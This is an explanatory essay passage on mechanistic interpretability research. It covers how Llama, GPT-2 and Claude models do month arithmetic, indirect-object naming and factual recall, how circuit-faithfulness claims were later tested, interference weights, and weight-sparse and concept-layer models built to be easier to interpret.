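The toy networks led to the wrong prediction about how Llama answers questions about months. These questions have the same exact symmetry as adding hours on a clock, and Llama has a month circle that reflects it. Yet Llama does the sum on circles with decimal periods and then makes many mistakes when the sum has to wrap around. Goodfire suggests that having limited parameters favors reusing one addition mechanism for several tasks, which does not apply to a toy network trained on a single task. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training models with and without other uses for addition.

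The toy networks were more useful as a guide to what to look for. Feucht and colleagues searched for sines and cosines of the sum, sorted neurons by period, and checked whether each neuron wrote to the circle that matched its activity. Nanda and colleagues had already found neurons grouped by frequency in this way. Goodfire says the team would not have found the mechanism without earlier work on how language models represent numbers, particularly the discovery of Fourier features.

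In the work on line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to predict quantities from the model's activity and to patch it, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then used a sparse dictionary of features to find the right ones, which were the character count, the line width and the characters remaining. Ten of the dictionary's features describe the count nearly as well as the curve does. But describing the computation with features requires a separate account of how each one affects the next, whereas the curve reduces the comparison to a rotation. They could draw the curve only because they knew which number it represented, and they expect this to be harder for concepts that have no obvious scale.

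All the detailed mechanisms here come from small or dated models. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. The month result is especially hard to extend to other models, because Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers only 55 percent of the questions that require counting past December. A model that answers nearly all of them correctly must have a better way to wrap around the end of the year, and it might not start with the same sum.

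## Language tasks with no algebraic structure

Sums, months and line widths all involve numbers, so researchers knew to look for circles and curves. Most requests to a language model involve no arithmetic. Nobody would expect to find a circle in the mechanism a model uses to choose between two names in a sentence, or to retrieve the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The symmetry argument's conclusion depends mainly on tasks like these.

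### Choosing between two names

The best-studied example is the John-and-Mary task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object, when a sentence mentions both people and then ends with "John gave a drink to". The researchers generated sentences by filling in 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

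One way to find the answer is to list the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do roughly this:

1. Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) work at the end of the sentence. They fetch the recorded position and use it to steer the next group of heads away from John.
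3. Name-mover heads also work at the end. They attend mostly to the other name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Two of the other groups together detect the repetition by a different route. A third performs a form of copy suppression, and the last contains backup heads for the name movers.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits, using activity from a sentence with three unrelated names, which revealed the name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards in the same way. The weights confirm part of this account. When the researchers passed the vector for a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less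 than 20 percent for an average head.

To measure how much the circuit explains, the researchers replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average over sentences containing three different names. The circuit alone preserved 87 percent of the gap between the logits of the two names. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting gaps. The two gaps stayed close to each other when they removed random heads or a whole group of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the gaps differ by up to 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56, so the circuit must leave out something that matters. It also leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 can't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

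Wang and colleagues predicted that if GPT-2 relies on repetition to rule out John, as their account holds, repeating Mary should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent.

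The task does have an exact symmetry, because swapping John and Mary throughout a sentence also swaps the answer. This helps keep the description short, since it doesn't have to mention particular names. But the symmetry doesn't determine the mechanism, since a model that always chose the first name in the sentence would have the same symmetry and would often be wrong. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe contains nothing that resembles a Fourier feature.

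### Later checks of the circuit

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the method of measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes, such as cutting connections between heads instead of removing whole heads, or taking the replacement activity from one sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave a median score well over 100 percent. Even with a procedure close to the original, scores varied so widely between sentences that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

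Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement activations partly defines the task. An average over similar sentences still carries the information that a name should come next, which a circuit would have to compute itself if the experimenter used zeros instead.

The replacement can even give the circuit the answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested sentences in which both names appear twice. The three-step method should fail on these because it crosses out both names. The full model still ranked the right name higher about 89 percent of the time, and the isolated circuit did better. When Mary appeared three times, the gap between the two names' logits was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

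Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such route from the second "Mary". Averaging therefore removes the evidence that Mary is repeated, and the circuit detects only John's repetition. The individual heads mostly kept their roles, and new circuits found for these sentences contained all the old heads plus some extra connections. These results therefore support the labels on the heads better than the claim that the heads carry out the three-step method.

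Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 is wrong on less than 1 percent of sentences, so a circuit can score well without reproducing any of its mistakes. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 99.5 percent of the time when GPT-2 chose the right name, but only 15.2 percent of the time when GPT-2 chose the wrong one, and otherwise gave the right answer. Automatically discovered circuits had the same weakness.

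Researchers can identify the parts of the model that produced the missing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular positions in the sentence and chose 63 additions. On new sentences, these raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on the model's correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The better description is much longer, though, and nobody has summarised the additions in a few steps.

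Even so, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls this circuit the closest approximation to a known right answer in a realistic language model. Researchers commonly use it to judge new methods for finding circuits.

### How to make an attribution graph

Wang and colleagues chose a task first and then looked for the heads that perform it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead start from a single prompt and trace which features led to the answer. They applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the sum 36 + 59. It has five steps:

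1. **Replace the neurons.** A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and a person can often label one by reading the passages that activate it.
2. **Add error terms.** The features don't reproduce the MLPs' output exactly. For the prompt in question, the researchers add the difference back as error nodes, which have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.
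3. **Draw the connections.** They calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
4. **Prune and group.** They delete the features and connections that contribute little, then group related features by hand.
5. **Intervene on the original model.** They suppress or swap a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

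The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, not Claude. But some of the agreement this step produces is automatic. The researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer always match the graph. For this reason, they rely most on changes in the model's final output.

The error nodes show how much of the calculation the features miss. They don't show a second gap, which is that the graph keeps the attention patterns fixed and so doesn't explain why each head attends where it does. In the John-and-Mary task, those patterns are most of what needs explaining.

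### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised the completion from similar sentences.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features both promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that skips the Texas features, so the two-step route explains only part of the answer.

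Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unchanged, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Such swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state.

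These interventions are good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step. They don't explain how the weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, which appears in the graph only as a connection between two groups of features.

In another example, this one about planning, Claude completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features altered the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model had not planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

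Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The same tests applied to addition and language

The table applies the tests of legibility to the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues and to the two language examples.

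| Test | Modular addition | Indirect-object circuit | Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it short? | One formula with five frequencies, but no short account of the MLP's inner step | 26 heads in seven groups | A few groups of features for one prompt |
| Does it match the weights? | Ten patterns rebuild the output matrix with under 0.55 percent error | The name movers' weights copy names, but the MLPs have no explanation | A trained substitute replaces the MLPs, and the attention patterns have no explanation |
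| Does it predict new behaviour? | Right answers for all 12,769 inputs | The confusion caused by repeating Mary, but only 15 percent of individual mistakes | Sacramento after a swap to California |
| Does it survive interventions? | Deleting ten directions destroys the ability to add | It keeps 87 percent of the logit gap but fails the hardest removal test | Changes to each group of features have the expected effects |

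The descriptions differ most in scope. The modular addition formula covers every possible input, the circuit covers 15 sentence templates, and the graph covers one prompt. The circuit and the graph are therefore only partial accounts of language tasks, and neither is close to a complete algorithm.

There is also less evidence that mechanisms for language tasks reappear when a model is retrained. The Clock algorithm reappeared whenever Nanda and colleagues retrained their main network. Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the output did not attend to the two names. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied a much simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. These heads tended to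 form after about 1,000 training steps in all four models, but their position varied. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the result doesn't establish that they have the same function in each model.

### Features in overlapping directions

Superposition is one proposed reason why the descriptions of language mechanisms are so partial. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works well enough if only a few features are active at once.

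Suppose that five features have to pass through two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The next layer is meant only to copy each feature, and it reads each one along the same direction. This gives five intended connections of strength 1. Because the directions overlap, each feature also has a connection of $\cos72^\circ\approx0.31$ to each of its two neighbours and $\cos144^\circ\approx-0.81$ to each of the other two. These 20 extra connections, out of 25 in total, are side effects of fitting five features into two dimensions. A researcher who knew all five features and read the connections from the weights would wrongly conclude that each feature is meant to suppress two others.

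In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such side effects interference weights. In their experiments with small artificial networks, the useful weights largely matched between two training runs, but the interference weights did not. One can identify an interference weight by removing it and checking that the loss does not increase.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows with an example from a one-layer transformer trained on text. The model can complete the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse, and it persists because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

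The researchers rewrote this model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, a unit of prediction error, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million connections, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, so the description stays long even though clearing away the interference makes the connections more meaningful.

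Superposition comes from having more features than dimensions, so it is mainly a matter of scale. Symmetry may still help indirectly by reducing the number of features a network needs. The modular addition network represents 113 numbers with a few frequencies and has 128 dimensions to hold them, whereas 113 unrelated facts could not be compressed in this way.

Interference weights are hard to find because the tools are limited. Thirty million features form about $9\times10^{14}$ ordered pairs, far too many to remove one at a time. Olah and colleagues say they developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem, because a graph for one prompt needs only the connections used on that prompt. They suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour across all prompts.

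### Many narrow rules

A second obstacle is that a model may do a task with a great many narrow rules that are each easy to follow but have no shorter summary. This could happen even if every feature had its own dimension. Possible examples are the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic and the 63 additions to the indirect-object circuit.

Factual knowledge is the clearest case. No rule generates the list of US state capitals, so a complete description of how a model recalls them has to include the list or specify where the weights store it. In modular addition, by contrast, symmetry lets one formula replace a table of 12,769 answers. The lack of symmetry or any other regularity therefore limits how short a description of factual recall can be.

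The mechanism for a language task can be described clearly even when the task has no algebraic structure. For example, working out the state, looking up its capital and making that name a more likely output is a short procedure that could apply to all 50 states. The table of capitals is long, but a person can read it and a program can check it row by row.

Symmetry in a task doesn't guarantee that a model's mechanism has a short description. Addition is exactly symmetric, yet language models seem to use many heuristics for it. A short description is hard to give partly because the facts lack regularity and partly because a large model learns so many facts and exceptions. Better tools could help researchers describe and check more of the rules, but they couldn't shorten a list of facts that has no pattern.

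### Training a model to have few connections

Researchers can make a model easier to interpret by changing how they train it instead of choosing a simpler task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

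They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is fixed at its average activity, and deleting the circuit's parts from the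 full model severely damages performance.

This is a nearly complete algorithm for a task with no arithmetic. It is a serious counterexample to the claim that only symmetric tasks produce legible mechanisms, though the task is very simple.

Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It responds to opening brackets, averages that response over the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Researchers can use this circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs, which they mostly cannot do with the indirect-object circuit.

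These examples are favourable. The researchers picked the tasks in advance and fully worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, spending about a day on each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this selection by sampling individual weights. For each weight, they found the places in a body of text where removing it changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied.

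About 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Sparsity helps, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to read, and they conclude that training a frontier model this way is infeasible. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

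### Putting named concepts before the output

A much less demanding approach makes only the last part of the model readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with about eight billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Then they added a layer between the transformer and its output and trained that layer to represent the concepts.

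Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, including those from parts with no named concept. A user can therefore see which concepts made a word more likely, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. The added layer accounts for 4 percent of the parameters.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, but this loss did not grow with scale, and the named concepts accounted for more of the predictions in larger models. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

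The method sacrifices little partly because it makes little of the model legible. The concept layer comes after the transformer has processed the text. It might reveal that a concept such as "contract law" raised a word's logit, but finding how the earlier layers determined that the concept applied still requires ordinary reverse-engineering. On the Dallas prompt, the method might identify the concepts that led to "Austin" without establishing whether the model first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. Weight-sparse training makes those intermediate steps easier to follow but sacrifices far more.

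### From small models to current ones

Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models will reveal patterns that also occur in frontier models. Neel Nanda, who helped explain the modular addition network, warns that people drawn to AI safety by theoretical arguments often form elegant hypotheses about toy models and never check them in the language models they care about. He considers this a crucial mistake because real models are messy, and researchers ultimately need to understand that mess. The month questions illustrate the danger, since Llama contains the expected circle but does the sum another way.

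Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activity between them. They changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal that predicts colons in code had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the two kinds of model share some features, but don't establish that they share a whole circuit.

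For current frontier models, the published findings are broader and less detailed. Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. According to the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability research, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. This finding distinguishes representations by how the model can use them, but it does not explain step by step how Claude completes a particular task.
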